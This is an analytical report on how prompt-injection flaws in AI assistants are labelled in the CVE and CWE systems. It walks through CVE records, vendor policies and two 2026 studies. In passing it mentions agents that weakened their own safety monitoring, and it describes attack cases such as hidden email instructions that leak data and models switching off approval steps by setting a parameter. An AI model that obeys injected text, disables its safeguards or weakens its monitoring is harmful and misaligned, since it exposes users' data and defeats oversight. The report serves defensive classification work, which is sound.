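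One could also blame neither. The AI security company Robust Intelligence (2024) described the control plane and the data plane of AI systems as "generally not distinct", unlike those of traditional software. If this is how the technology works, obeying a stranger is a property of the model rather than a defect, and the only possible mistake is to use the model where a stranger's instructions might reach it.

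In CWE-1427, MITRE in effect takes the model maker's side, because the definition blames the way the product constructs its prompts.

### The CVE Program's rules

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) face a version of this dispute whenever they have to decide whether a reported flaw in an AI product should get a CVE number. At a workshop in October 2024, Art Manion and Kent Landfield presented new rules under which these decisions no longer depend on whether the technology is cloud, AI or anything else (CVE Program, 2024).

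It was harder to agree on actual cases. The program's AI working group asked its members which cases they would assign a CVE ID, and in January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) called the results "surprisingly mixed". That month the CVE Board (2025), which approves the program's rules, supported a blog post to explain the group's recommendations and gather comments, so that formal guidance wouldn't surprise anyone. The post, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, was published on February 18. CWE's AI working group had commented on it. The next day, the CVE Board (2025) noted that the CWE group's work on new and revised CWE entries helps CNAs with unclear cases.

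By October 2025 the CVE group had also drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE number. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models.

The CVE Program's binding *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on August 25, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes conditions or behaviors that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A CNA must not decide whether to assign a CVE number based solely on the type of technology, including AI.

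The email assistant has a vulnerability under this definition, whichever company is to blame. The rule that strangers may not read the user's bank letters is an implicit policy, even if nobody has written it down. If a CNA can't decide after a good-faith effort whether an issue is a vulnerability, it should assign a number anyway, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

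But a number doesn't establish the cause. Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, said at the vulnerability management conference VulnCon in April 2026 that teams need to understand why a vulnerability exists in order to fix it and prevent it from recurring (SecurityBrief, *FIRST conference highlights AI & CVE disclosure push*, 2026).

### CISA's position that AI is software

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been the most prominent advocate of treating AI like other software. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (Lai and Spring, August 2023) described AI as software that does "fancy data processing" and argued that its makers should follow the security practices the industry already expects, including the use of CVE numbers. For example, a program that loads model files should resist attempts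 to run untrusted code hidden in them. Spring has maintained this position. His later post with Divjot Singh Bawa, *AI Red Teaming*, was about fitting AI red teaming (testing by simulated attack) into established software testing, and his 2026 VulnCon talk was titled *AI Systems Are Software Systems*.

Lai and Spring accepted that ordinary practices would not cover some problems specific to AI, such as inputs that make a car misread the road. They called these "practically different" from standard input validation, even if the two are conceptually similar. The distinction also fits prompt injection well, though it wasn't among their examples. Conceptually, the email assistant fails to validate its input, but in practice nobody knows how to write the validator.

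They also argued that such problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can often do so by breaking into the computer it runs on. Those priorities are sensible for a developer with many conventional flaws to fix. The argument is less convincing for an assistant with tools, since emailing someone is much easier than breaking into a mail server.

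CISA's position that AI is software helps assign responsibility more than it helps classify flaws. It means AI's makers can't dismiss a flaw as inexplicable. But software can have hundreds of kinds of weakness, and we can't tell from this position which one the email assistant has.

### Where OpenAI and NVIDIA draw the line

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. Its November 2025 CVE policy covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software and data (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which it says include jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and asks people to report those through other channels.

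The policy doesn't name prompt injection. If OpenAI had made the email assistant, a researcher could report the stolen letters as a breach of confidentiality, and OpenAI could conceivably answer that the model had only bypassed a policy. The researcher would have the better argument, because OpenAI defines its scope by what a flaw could compromise.

Even then, the flaw might not get a CVE number. OpenAI generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes, including those that users must act to fix, but not to flaws on its own servers. This makes some sense for customers, who have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs a server. But it is a problem for anyone counting weaknesses, because the CVE list could include a failure in a downloaded program and omit the same failure on a website.

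A vendor's policy isn't always final. If an alleged vulnerability is already public and the responsible CNA declines to assign a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the CVE Program requires a Root, an organisation that supervises CNAs, to decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign the number.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a broader argument for leaving models out. It proposes two tests for giving a model a CVE number:

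- The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property.
- The issue must be unique to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it.

According to NVIDIA, models almost never pass either test. It compares the situation to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data from a database one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that exposes it. NVIDIA makes one possible exception, for a model poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behavior. Users can identify the poisoned file and replace it.

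NVIDIA's claim that a misled model "applies its parameters as trained" doesn't show that the model has no flaw, since a program with a buffer overflow also executes its code as written. Whether a model is flawed depends on what its maker intended, and makers now train models to rank a tool result below the user's request. A model that instead obeys a stranger's instructions in a tool result has failed by that standard. The comparison with SQL is also incomplete, because a software company building on a model has no equivalent of the parameterized query.

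The second test is stronger. Customers wouldn't know what to update from a CVE number that records only that a model is open to prompt injection. But that is an objection to assigning CVE numbers to models, not to creating a weakness class. CWE exists to describe mistakes that many products share, so the problem's presence in every model is a reason to add an entry, provided that somebody could do something differently.

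### When the maker accepts the risk

The software company might admit that it knew a stranger could mislead the model and released the assistant anyway because customers wanted the convenience. Companies often accept risks, but here the user bears the risk.

The CVE Program's rules on default settings address a similar problem. Under these rules, a CNA should treat a default as a vulnerability if it causes surprising security behavior or allows direct exploitation. The CNA may excuse a widely known default that the maker documents consistently, and it should not count an authorized user's well-documented change as a vulnerability. An assistant that can send mail without approval by default therefore looks vulnerable, but a user who switches off an approval step after a clear warning has accepted the risk.

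Makers could abuse the exception for documented defaults. A maker could write in the manual that the assistant "may act on the content of messages", which would be accurate, but few readers would realize from this that a stranger could get their bank letters.

### The case for a separate system

Some researchers think vulnerability disclosure is the wrong model for AI. In February 2025, the organisers of the hacker conference DEF CON called for a fundamental overhaul of AI security practices, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). Yonatan Keller of the security company Zafran (*No CVE, no problem?*) attributes part of the difficulty to the assumption in traditional classifications that a vulnerability is a defect in a product.

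Cattell and Ghosh (2024) give the most detailed version of the objection in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*. They divide reports about machine learning systems into three kinds. Infrastructure reports concern conventional flaws in the software around a model, which the existing CVE process can handle. Error reports concern wrong answers, either isolated ones within a model's normal error rate or systematic ones that better training data would correct. Model design failure reports concern cases where someone manipulates the input to change the output. Better data doesn't fix these failures, and all models of a similar type share them. They add that such failures may be unsolvable with current technology, and that vendors therefore tend to call them low priority or out of scope.

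Their paper says little about prompt injection, but the email assistant's failure has most of the features of a design failure. The assistant also lacks an approval step, which is a conventional flaw, so a single theft could produce two kinds of report, one for the design failure and one for the missing step.

Two older cases suggest that the existing process treated flaws in a product differently from flaws in a model's judgment. Proofpoint's email filter got a CVE number because it returned its exact scores, which made it easier for attackers to copy the model. Proofpoint applied a conventional fix by revealing less. Researchers also found a way to fool Cylance's malware detector, where the model's judgment was at fault. The coordination centre CERT published a note about it, but the flaw never got a CVE number. Two cases don't establish a rule, and both predate the technology-neutral rules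 of 2024.

Cattell and Ghosh proposed a parallel process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. A maker would publish a model card, a document describing what its model is for, and adjudicators would judge reports against it. The process would also cover bias and other harms that CVE excludes. This is reasonable for a complaint that a hiring model treats some applicants unfairly. But it would split the record of a prompt injection incident between two systems, and security teams might see only half of it. Whether this split is necessary depends on how well the existing rules can be applied to the features that make models hard to classify.

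### Flaws that appear only some of the time

Cattell and Ghosh observe that many model problems have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. They give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is therefore nearly useless, but a report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get any message past the filter. They place incidents on a spectrum, from those that are unacceptable even once to those that matter only in aggregate, across billions of data points.

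The email assistant is near the first end. Suppose a stranger's line works on one message in a thousand. A stranger who sends it to 10,000 users can expect to steal bank letters from about ten of them, at almost no cost. The same error rate would be excellent in a spam filter, where each error wastes a few seconds of the user's time.

Conventional flaws can also be unreliable to exploit. In a race condition, an attacker may have to act in the brief gap between when a program checks a file and when it uses that file, and most attempts may fail. Analysts still call the race condition a weakness because the gap exists in the code on every run, even when the attack fails.

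The same reasoning works for the email assistant if the analyst looks at the product. Every time the program runs, there is an unchecked route from a stranger's message through the model to the sending tool, and an analyst can find it by reading the design. The attack's success rate then affects how severe the vulnerability is, not whether it exists. The reasoning doesn't work for the model alone, because an analyst can observe only a rate there, and somebody has to decide what rate is too high.

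A maker's own statements can sometimes replace that threshold. If the maker advertises that its assistant never acts on instructions in incoming mail, one successful attack disproves the claim. Cattell and Ghosh's model cards would provide such statements, as would the "explicit" security policy in CVE's definition. But by this standard, a maker who promises little would have few vulnerabilities.

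### Fixes that only lower the success rate

Suppose the software company responds to the theft by adding a filter for suspicious messages, and the attack's success rate falls from 5% to 1%. A month later, someone gets past the filter with new wording. It isn't obvious whether this is a new vulnerability, the old one, or none at all.

The rules support more than one answer. A CNA should assign a number whether or not a fix exists. If a fix is incomplete, the CNA may treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability, and may give it a new number or use the old one. But a CNA should not normally count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw of its own.

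That last rule suits antivirus software, which will always miss some malicious programs. Applied carelessly, it would exempt nearly all prompt injection, because filters and the instruction hierarchy are also inherently imperfect. A taxonomy should therefore assess a defense separately from the system it protects. If a virus evades a scanner and spreads through a hole in the mail program, the hole is a vulnerability even though the scanner's miss is not. Similarly, if new wording gets an injection past the filter, the filter's miss is not a vulnerability, but the assistant's unchecked route to the sending tool still is.

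CVE records are harder to keep for hosted models. A record should identify the fixed versions of a product, but as Cattell and Ghosh point out, users of an online service usually can't see which version they have, and once the vendor changes the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem. A vendor that has only reduced an attack's success rate also hasn't fixed the problem.

The rules' treatment of cryptography is a more promising precedent. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, and some old ones became insecure as computers grew faster. CNAs may treat this as a new vulnerability even though the product's code hasn't changed. The corresponding CWE entry, CWE-328, is named Use of Weak Hash, so it describes the mistake of choosing an inadequate component. The software company can't repair the mathematics of a hash function, just as it can't retrain somebody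 else's model, but it can stop relying on the function.

An entry on the same pattern would describe a product that relies on a model to resist instructions in untrusted text when the model can't provide that protection. It would identify a mistake the software company can correct, without claiming that the company built its prompt badly. Unlike a developer with a weak hash, who can switch to a strong one, the developer of an email assistant has no fully resistant model to switch to and must instead make the product rely less on the model's resistance.

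### One model in thousands of products

A popular model may be built into thousands of email programs. If all of them follow the same malicious instruction in a stranger's email, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) has to decide whether to count one vulnerability or thousands.

Products that are vulnerable because they contain the same code share one CVE number. Other products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, as an email program does when it sends its prompts to a model on another company's servers. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each known vulnerable product gets its own number. If there isn't, they all share one. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate numbers.

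An analyst can answer this question by looking at designs, which makes it a better question than which company deserves the blame. For the stolen letters, a secure way exists. The program can require approval for new recipients or keep the stranger's text away from the model that plans the work, as CaMeL does. Each program that omits such a measure has its own vulnerability, and its developers can fix it without waiting for the others.

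The flaw would belong to the model, however, if the stranger's line made the assistant misreport what the bank wrote. No known design guarantees that a stranger's mail won't distort a current model's summary of it, so by the same rule, one CVE number would cover all the programs that use that model. If the model's maker is a CNA, a software company that noticed the flaw would have to notify the maker and let it decide first whether to assign a number. The maker might well consider a distorted summary a matter of model behavior and outside its policy. Other makers' models would have the same problem, so NVIDIA's objection to numbers that restate a general property would be strong here.

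The test suggests that an analyst choosing a CWE label should name the missing safeguard if the model can be used securely. If it can't, applying CWE-1427 would mean blaming the software company for omitting a step that nobody knows how to perform.

### Misread instructions without an attacker

Models also misread instructions when nobody is attacking them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The email client that Zverev and colleagues tested carried out a harmless request in a message about a team-building event.

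The CVE Program advises CNAs not to call something a vulnerability unless it has a security impact. Its examples of impact include greater access for an attacker, reduced availability, and any other violation of security policy, so an attacker doesn't have to cause the impact. But the definition does require that someone could exploit the flaw, so it makes sense to ask whether a person could cause the same failure on purpose.

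The email client's failure counts as a vulnerability because a stranger could deliberately send a request worded the same way. A class for data-instruction conflation should therefore cover the failure whatever the sender's motives.

OpenAI's cases seem different. By the company's description, the agents received instructions from a legitimate source and misjudged how much those instructions allowed. A perfect record of who wrote each word wouldn't have helped, so the failure isn't data-instruction conflation. An outsider could benefit from this error only by influencing the routine instructions.

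A security taxonomy can still describe part of this failure. If an agent can switch off its own monitoring but doesn't need to for its work, the product has an unnecessary privilege, which CWE-250 covers whether an attacker, a careless employee or a model acting in error uses it. The fix is an ordinary permission setting. The agent's misjudgment is a reliability and alignment problem, and a report about it would fit better in a process like Cattell and Ghosh's, where a flaw doesn't have to be exploitable to count.

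## How have real vulnerabilities been labelled?

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) have to label vulnerabilities as reports come in, even though researchers haven't agreed on the cause of prompt injection. Their choices test the CWE entries in practice. If the entries work, similar failures in different products should have similar labels, and developers should be able to use the labels to find the mistake.

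### Counting the records

CWE-1427 was still rarely used in late 2026. GCVE listed 19 vulnerabilities under it in mid-October, and CIRCL listed 29 in mid-November. Both databases copy these records from the CVE list, and CNAs published at least eight of the ten additional records between October 20 and November 11, so use of the label seems to be growing quickly. For comparison, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')* listed 28,615 vulnerabilities in September 2026. SQL injection is a much older problem, though, and CWE-1427 has existed only since November 2024.

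The count also depends on the database. The vulnerability site vuln.today showed only 17 records under CWE-1427 in late November.

Nobody appears to have published a count of CVE records that mention prompt injection, and a simple search wouldn't produce a reliable one. A record can name an attack pattern from CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attacks, but CIRCL shows no CAPEC pattern linked to CWE-1427. Searching the descriptions for "prompt injection" would miss EchoLeak, a well-known flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, because Microsoft describes it as "Ai command injection".

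Counting the records labelled CWE-1427 misses some of MITRE's own examples. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* lists the real vulnerabilities that MITRE uses to illustrate the entry, including CVE-2023-32786 and CVE-2024-5184. Neither was among the 19 records that GCVE listed under CWE-1427 in October, probably because CNAs had labelled them before the entry existed.

### Two studies of open-source software

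Two studies from 2026 examined the labels on AI-related vulnerabilities more broadly. In the first, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the security advisories that the code-hosting site GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They used keywords such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 advisories about 133 software packages. These advisories had 99 different CWE labels. The most common was code injection (CWE-94), with 24 advisories, followed by command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), with 22 each. Deserialization turns stored data back into a program's working objects, and an attacker can sometimes use it to run code.

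The researchers judged that 260 of the advisories concerned packages built for language models or often used with them. They classified a random sample of 100 of these using OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. Prompt injection applied to 18 of the 100. The advisories come from one source and cover one year, and if the sample is representative, about 47 of the 260 involve prompt injection.

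The most common CWE labels on those 18 advisories were command injection, with five, and cross-site scripting, with four. The paper lists every risk-label pairing that occurred at least four times. CWE-1427 isn't among them, so at most three of the 18 could have had that label, although it was available throughout the period.

Shifat and colleagues found no coding weakness specific to language models. However, they drew this conclusion largely from existing labels, which weakens it as evidence against a new class. An advisory writer who found a new kind of mistake would still have had to choose an existing CWE entry. The figures do show that people who write advisories about prompt injection mostly use older, general labels.

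In the second study, *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) classified vulnerabilities by how they are exploited. They took 230 open-source components from huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in them from three public databases. Five researchers then checked whether each exploit depended on a language model. They labelled the 41 that did "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities. Another 75 were in software that works with language models, but an attacker could exploit them without involving the model. In one of those, an attacker could reach files through an ordinary request to a chat program.

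Of the 41, 65.9% had one of four labels: code injection (CWE-94), SQL injection (CWE-89), command injection (CWE-77) or the general entry for injection (CWE-74). Ma and colleagues argue that these labels can't fully capture the model's part in the attack. Their own taxonomy sorts the vulnerabilities by what happens to the model's output:

| Category | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The product runs code or an expression that the model generated | 20 |
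| The product runs a database query that the model generated | 7 |
| The model chooses a tool or its arguments, leading to a privileged action | 7 |
| The product displays the model's output unsafely, for example as part of a web page | 4 |
| The code that parses the model's output or passes it on handles it unsafely | 3 |

The studies counted different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether language models bring anything new. Shifat and colleagues included flaws that an attacker could exploit without involving a model, and Ma and colleagues removed them. This choice had a large effect on the labels. The four classes that cover 65.9% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities cover at most about 23% of the 295 GitHub advisories.

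They also asked different questions. Shifat and colleagues asked whether the mistake in the code was new, while Ma and colleagues asked whether the label revealed how the attack worked. A flaw in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, shows how both groups can be right. The product ran a model's SQL queries without restriction, so an attacker could get the model to write an `ATTACH DATABASE` command that created files on the server. Running untrusted SQL is an old mistake, and "SQL injection" would be a fair label, but it wouldn't show that a model wrote the query. Shifat and colleagues agree on this point, having found that GitHub's advisories have no field to record a model's involvement.

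The LlamaIndex flaw is also relevant to the choice of repair. Ma and colleagues asked AI agents to fix the vulnerabilities, and one agent tried to block dangerous SQL keywords, but its filter also rejected harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach". The developers' own patch made the database refuse the attach operation itself, whatever the query looked like. The top-rated measure in CWE-1427, sanitizing input, is closer to the agent's fix than to the developers' patch.

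On average, the repair agents fixed 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for the other 75. The developers' patches for the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities were also larger, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the others. This suggests that a model's involvement affects repair in practice, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Without controls, the odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times those for the other vulnerabilities. When the researchers controlled for factors such as programming language and severity together, the odds ratio was 0.78, which is closer to no difference.

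We learn little about data-instruction conflation itself from either study. Ma and colleagues treated the question of how an attacker tricks the model as outside their scope, and tested patches by replaying malicious outputs. Their categories therefore describe what the product does after the model has been tricked. The email assistant fits the category for tools. But the OpsTree REMS assistant, which could reveal its hidden instructions to a user, doesn't fit any category well, because the harm was in the text of the answer and the product did nothing unsafe with that text.

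### Similar failures with different labels

Individual records show how CNAs have applied the entries:

| Record | Product | Reported problem | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab | Prompt injection exposes a private issue | CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2025-31363 | Mattermost | Prompt injection exposes data on a server | CWE-1426 |
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | "Ai command injection" discloses information | CWE-77, later CWE-74 |
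| CVE-2025-62453 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code | An attacker can bypass a security feature | CWE-1426 and CWE-693 |
| CVE-2026-18733 | Strands Agents Tools | A prompt turns off an approval step | CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2026-123653 | DeepSeek-Reasonix | Untrusted input reaches a coding agent's prompt | CWE-1427 and CWE-349 |
| CVE-2026-106020 | Johnson Controls installer | Search-order hijacking | CWE-1427 |

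The first three records concern the theft of private data. GitLab, a platform for software development, published its record in February 2025. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an item in a project's list of bugs and tasks. GitLab chose CWE-1427 and used the name of that CWE entry as the record's title.

Two months later Mattermost, which makes team chat software, disclosed a similar flaw. According to GCVE, a user could inject a prompt through the AI plugin's connection to Jira, a project-tracking program, and extract data from a server that the victim could reach. Mattermost attributed the flaw to a failure to restrict which domains the model could ask to contact. It chose CWE-1426, the entry for unvalidated output. That entry fits the explanation, although MITRE discourages using it as a label.

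EchoLeak is the best-known real case like the email assistant. An outsider could send an email whose hidden instructions made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak the recipient's data. Microsoft published the CVE record in June 2025. A copy of the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows the original label, CWE-77, and a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The label changed to CWE-74 on February 20, 2026, according to the change history in yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and GCVE (2025) also gives CWE-74.

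Microsoft originally chose CWE-77, which matched the advice in CWE-1426, although the more specific CWE-1427 had existed for seven months. The later change made the label even more general.

These three companies gave theft by prompt injection three different labels: a problem with the model's input, a problem with its output, and injection in general. The public descriptions are short, so the underlying code may differ more than they suggest. Still, each company could defend its label using MITRE's text, so the taxonomy does poorly on the test of repeatability.

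Microsoft's other record, CVE-2025-62453, is harder to assess. The company labelled it with CWE-1426 and CWE-693, Protection Mechanism Failure, both of which MITRE discourages. The description repeats the name of CWE-1426 and adds that an authorized attacker could bypass a security feature locally. It doesn't identify the feature or explain how the model's output got past it, so a developer elsewhere would learn very little from the record even if it had a different label.

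GCVE listed only three records under CWE-1426 in July 2026. The third, CVE-2025-55074, is another Mattermost flaw. Weak permissions let users find out when others had read a channel. The affected plugin runs AI agents, but the description includes nothing about model output, and a label for missing authorization would have fit better. This looks like the kind of misinterpretation that MITRE warns about.

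### A label for anything called prompt injection

MITRE warns in its mapping comment for CWE-1427 that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause, but several CNAs have used the label for them.

Two records from October 2026 have "Indirect Prompt Injection" in their titles and CWE-1427 as their only label. They concern Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, whose agents could run an attacker's commands after reading a hostile web page. CVE-2026-54142, in a desktop assistant called OpenHuman, is an even closer match to the email assistant. According to vuln.today, a message to a connected Gmail, Slack or Notion account could make OpenHuman's background agents send or forward email. OpenHuman had an approval step but treated actions outside a chat as already approved, so the user never saw a request.

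A second OpenHuman record, CVE-2026-54140, is a real example of the tool description case. The product copied the descriptions of outside tools into the prompt verbatim, and its injection detector checked only the user's messages. This record, too, is labelled CWE-1427.

The record for a chatbot called Millie describes something much closer to a jailbreak. A user could phrase a question so that the model carried out a forbidden request by answering "true". According to the description on GCVE, this evaded restrictions from the model's training. INCIBE, the CNA, labelled it CWE-1427. The record lists version 3.6.0 as both affected and fixed, so it may not have been reviewed carefully.

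Lavish, an editor that works with AI agents, is at the other extreme. Its local server didn't check who was sending it requests, so a malicious website could read the user's files and add prompts to an agent's queue. GitHub's record has four labels, including missing authentication (CWE-306) and improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting (CWE-1427). Missing authentication explains the whole attack. The agent followed text that arrived through the proper channel for prompts, and building the prompt better would not have revealed that the text came from a stranger.

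In these records, analysts seem to have assigned CWE-1427 based on the name of the attack. The label would therefore help readers find incidents that involve prompt injection, but it fails the test of naming a cause. The mapping comment may still have influenced analysts who chose other labels, but their records wouldn't appear under CWE-1427.

### Where the label fits

CWE-1427 works better when a product puts an outsider's text in a part of the prompt meant for trusted instructions. A companion tool for the task manager Vikunja copied project titles and task descriptions into what CIRCL's record calls the coding agent's "authoritative instruction block". Anyone who could edit a project could therefore give instructions to a colleague's coding agent. The developer had built the prompt badly, which is the flaw CWE-1427 describes, and could fix it in code.

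The programming tool Eclipse Theia had a similar flaw, according to GCVE. It automatically loaded prompt templates from any project the user opened, and these could replace the agent's system prompt. This record is also labelled CWE-1427.

A vulnerability in DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding agent, has two labels. VulDB, a vulnerability database and CNA, located the flaw in a function that finds documents for the agent's memory. The file name of the published exploit refers to AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents in a software project. Such a file is supposed to influence the agent, much like a tool description, but its author may have no right to run commands on the user's computer. The second label VulDB gave, CWE-349, covers untrusted data accepted with trusted data. It helps because it identifies misplaced trust as part of the problem.

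OpenClaw, the assistant that put outside messages in its system channel, had much the same flaw as Vikunja, but its record is labelled CWE-501, Trust Boundary Violation. Across the four products, CNAs used three different sets of labels for text in the wrong place. All are reasonable, but a search for any one CWE number would miss at least one of these products.

DeepSeek-Reasonix also illustrates a limit of the CVE record format. VulDB could report two weaknesses in it but had no structured way to relate them, because a CVE record only lists its CWE labels side by side. MITRE, by contrast, can show in its examples for CWE-1427 that one weakness led to another.

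### Safeguards that the model could switch off

The Strands Agents records describe a mistake that the CWE-1427 label does not capture. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is a set of tools that developers can give to an AI agent. One of them runs commands on the computer, normally after asking a person for approval. But the model could turn off the approval step itself by setting the tool's `non_interactive` parameter to true, so an attacker who could influence the model only had to get it to do that.

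Amazon published this flaw as CVE-2026-18733 on August 3, 2026. Three weeks later it published CVE-2026-78379, in which a prompt could turn off approval for a tool that runs Python code by passing a similar parameter through another tool. In October it published CVE-2026-115415, in which a prompt could disable the masking of passwords and other secrets. Amazon labelled all three only as CWE-1427.

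MoviePilot, an unrelated program, had the same problem. It checked commands against a list of dangerous ones, but the model could bypass the check by setting `confirm_dangerous` to true. VulnCheck, a security company that also acts as a CNA, titled the record "Command Injection" and labelled it CWE-1427.

In all four cases, the product let the model switch off a safeguard meant to restrain it. The mistake has recurred in products from different makers, and developers can fix it completely by keeping the switch out of the model's reach. An older CWE entry, CWE-807 (Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision), describes the mistake fairly well. Following the advice in CWE-1427 would leave the switch within the model's reach. No one can know whether a different label would have led Amazon to look for the second and third switches sooner.

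At least six records under CWE-1427 describe a missing or bypassed approval step or command check. They are the first two Strands records, MoviePilot, Vibe-Trading, LangAlpha and the OpenHuman flaw involving connected accounts. These descriptions often identify a better repair than any in the CWE-1427 entry.

### A probable typing error

CVE-2026-106020 probably has nothing to do with language models. Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment, published it on November 6, 2026, for the installer of EasyIO Neo IO Manager. According to the description, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting "allows Search Order Hijacking", an attack in which someone places a malicious file where a program will find it before the genuine one. The underlying weakness is CWE-427, Uncontrolled Search Path Element, whose number differs by one digit from CWE-1427, the entry for LLM prompting.

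The other details support this explanation. The attacker needs local access and high privileges, as is common for flaws in installers. vuln.today describes the attack without mentioning a language model, yet lists it under CWE-1427. CISA added its own risk assessment to the record on November 10, and the label stayed the same.

A typing error could also explain why the description mentions LLM prompting. Four Salesforce records under CWE-1427 have the same sentence structure as this description, with the name of the weakness, the product, the word "allows" and the name of an attack pattern. Both companies used Vulnogram, a program for writing CVE records, and the matching sentences suggest a template. If so, entering one wrong number would also have put the wrong weakness name in the description.

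A single error affects more than 3% of the 29 records under CWE-1427, though it would hardly matter among the 28,615 for SQL injection. Johnson Controls rated the vulnerability in question 8.6 out of 10, so the error also affects any analysis of how severe CWE-1427 flaws are.

### How reliable are CWE labels in general?

MITRE's data suggest that labelling has improved overall. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) drew on 39,080 CVE records. CNAs had supplied a CWE label for 67% of them, up from 53% in the previous year's data. Among the labels for the 25 top-ranked weaknesses, the share that MITRE discourages fell from 10.19% to 5.42%.

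A change in method may explain part of that improvement. In earlier years, MITRE converted labels to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses used by the US National Vulnerability Database. In 2025 it counted the labels as CNAs had supplied them, though it reports that discouraged labels would have declined under the old method too. The conversion could hide specific classes. For example, 88 records were labelled CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges, but the old method would have counted them under CWE-250's parent, CWE-269. The same conversion could hide a new entry for AI.

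The share of discouraged labels also doesn't measure whether the permitted ones are right. MITRE allows CWE-1427, so the Johnson Controls record would count as good practice by this measure. The Mattermost record that attributes its flaw to unrestricted domains would count as bad practice, although its label matches its description better than the Johnson Controls label matches its own.

VulnCheck, Salesforce, Amazon and GitLab published at least 16 of the 29 records in this class, so a change of policy at any one of them could noticeably alter the total even if the software stayed the same. MITRE considers a comparison of individual CNAs potentially informative but left it out of its 2025 analysis.

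Analysts' software may also influence which class they choose. In the Lavish record, GitHub gives the full names of the other three weaknesses but leaves the name of CWE-1427 blank, possibly because the software behind the record didn't yet include that entry. Analysts are less likely to choose a class that their software doesn't offer, so the popularity of CWE-77 and CWE-94 doesn't prove that those classes fit better.

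The records also omit many failures. OpenAI doesn't generally assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, while Microsoft gave one to EchoLeak even though Copilot is a fully hosted service. Both studies covered only open-source software. We therefore can't use the low count for CWE-1427 to estimate how common prompt injection is, and a rise in the count might only mean that more vendors have begun to report it.

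To test the entries directly, several analysts would independently label the same detailed reports. Shifat and colleagues did something similar with OWASP's risks. Their two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for CWE-1427 and its neighbours. It can't be calculated from the public records, because each usually shows only one CNA's choice and almost never includes the CNA's reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

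## What do the OWASP and MITRE ATLAS lists classify, and can they stand in for a weakness class?

CVE Numbering Authorities have given similar prompt injections quite different CWE labels, and few of those labels show that a language model was involved. Security teams also use two lists made for AI. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks the main risks of language-model applications, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems. OWASP ranked prompt injection first in 2023, more than a year before MITRE added CWE-1427. If these lists describe the failure well enough, CWE may not need a better entry for it.

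### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications classifies risks, a looser category than weaknesses. Some entries name an attack, such as prompt injection. Others name an impact, such as sensitive information disclosure, and a few come close to naming a mistake, such as improper output handling. Mixing these does little harm in a list meant to help developers set priorities, but the entries overlap because a single theft can involve all three.

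OWASP released a first draft of its Top 10 for LLMs in May 2023, version 1.1 that October and the 2025 edition in November 2024, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that the third edition came out on August 4, 2026.

| Risk, by its 2026 name | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
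|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4, as model denial of service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9, as overreliance | 9 | 7 |
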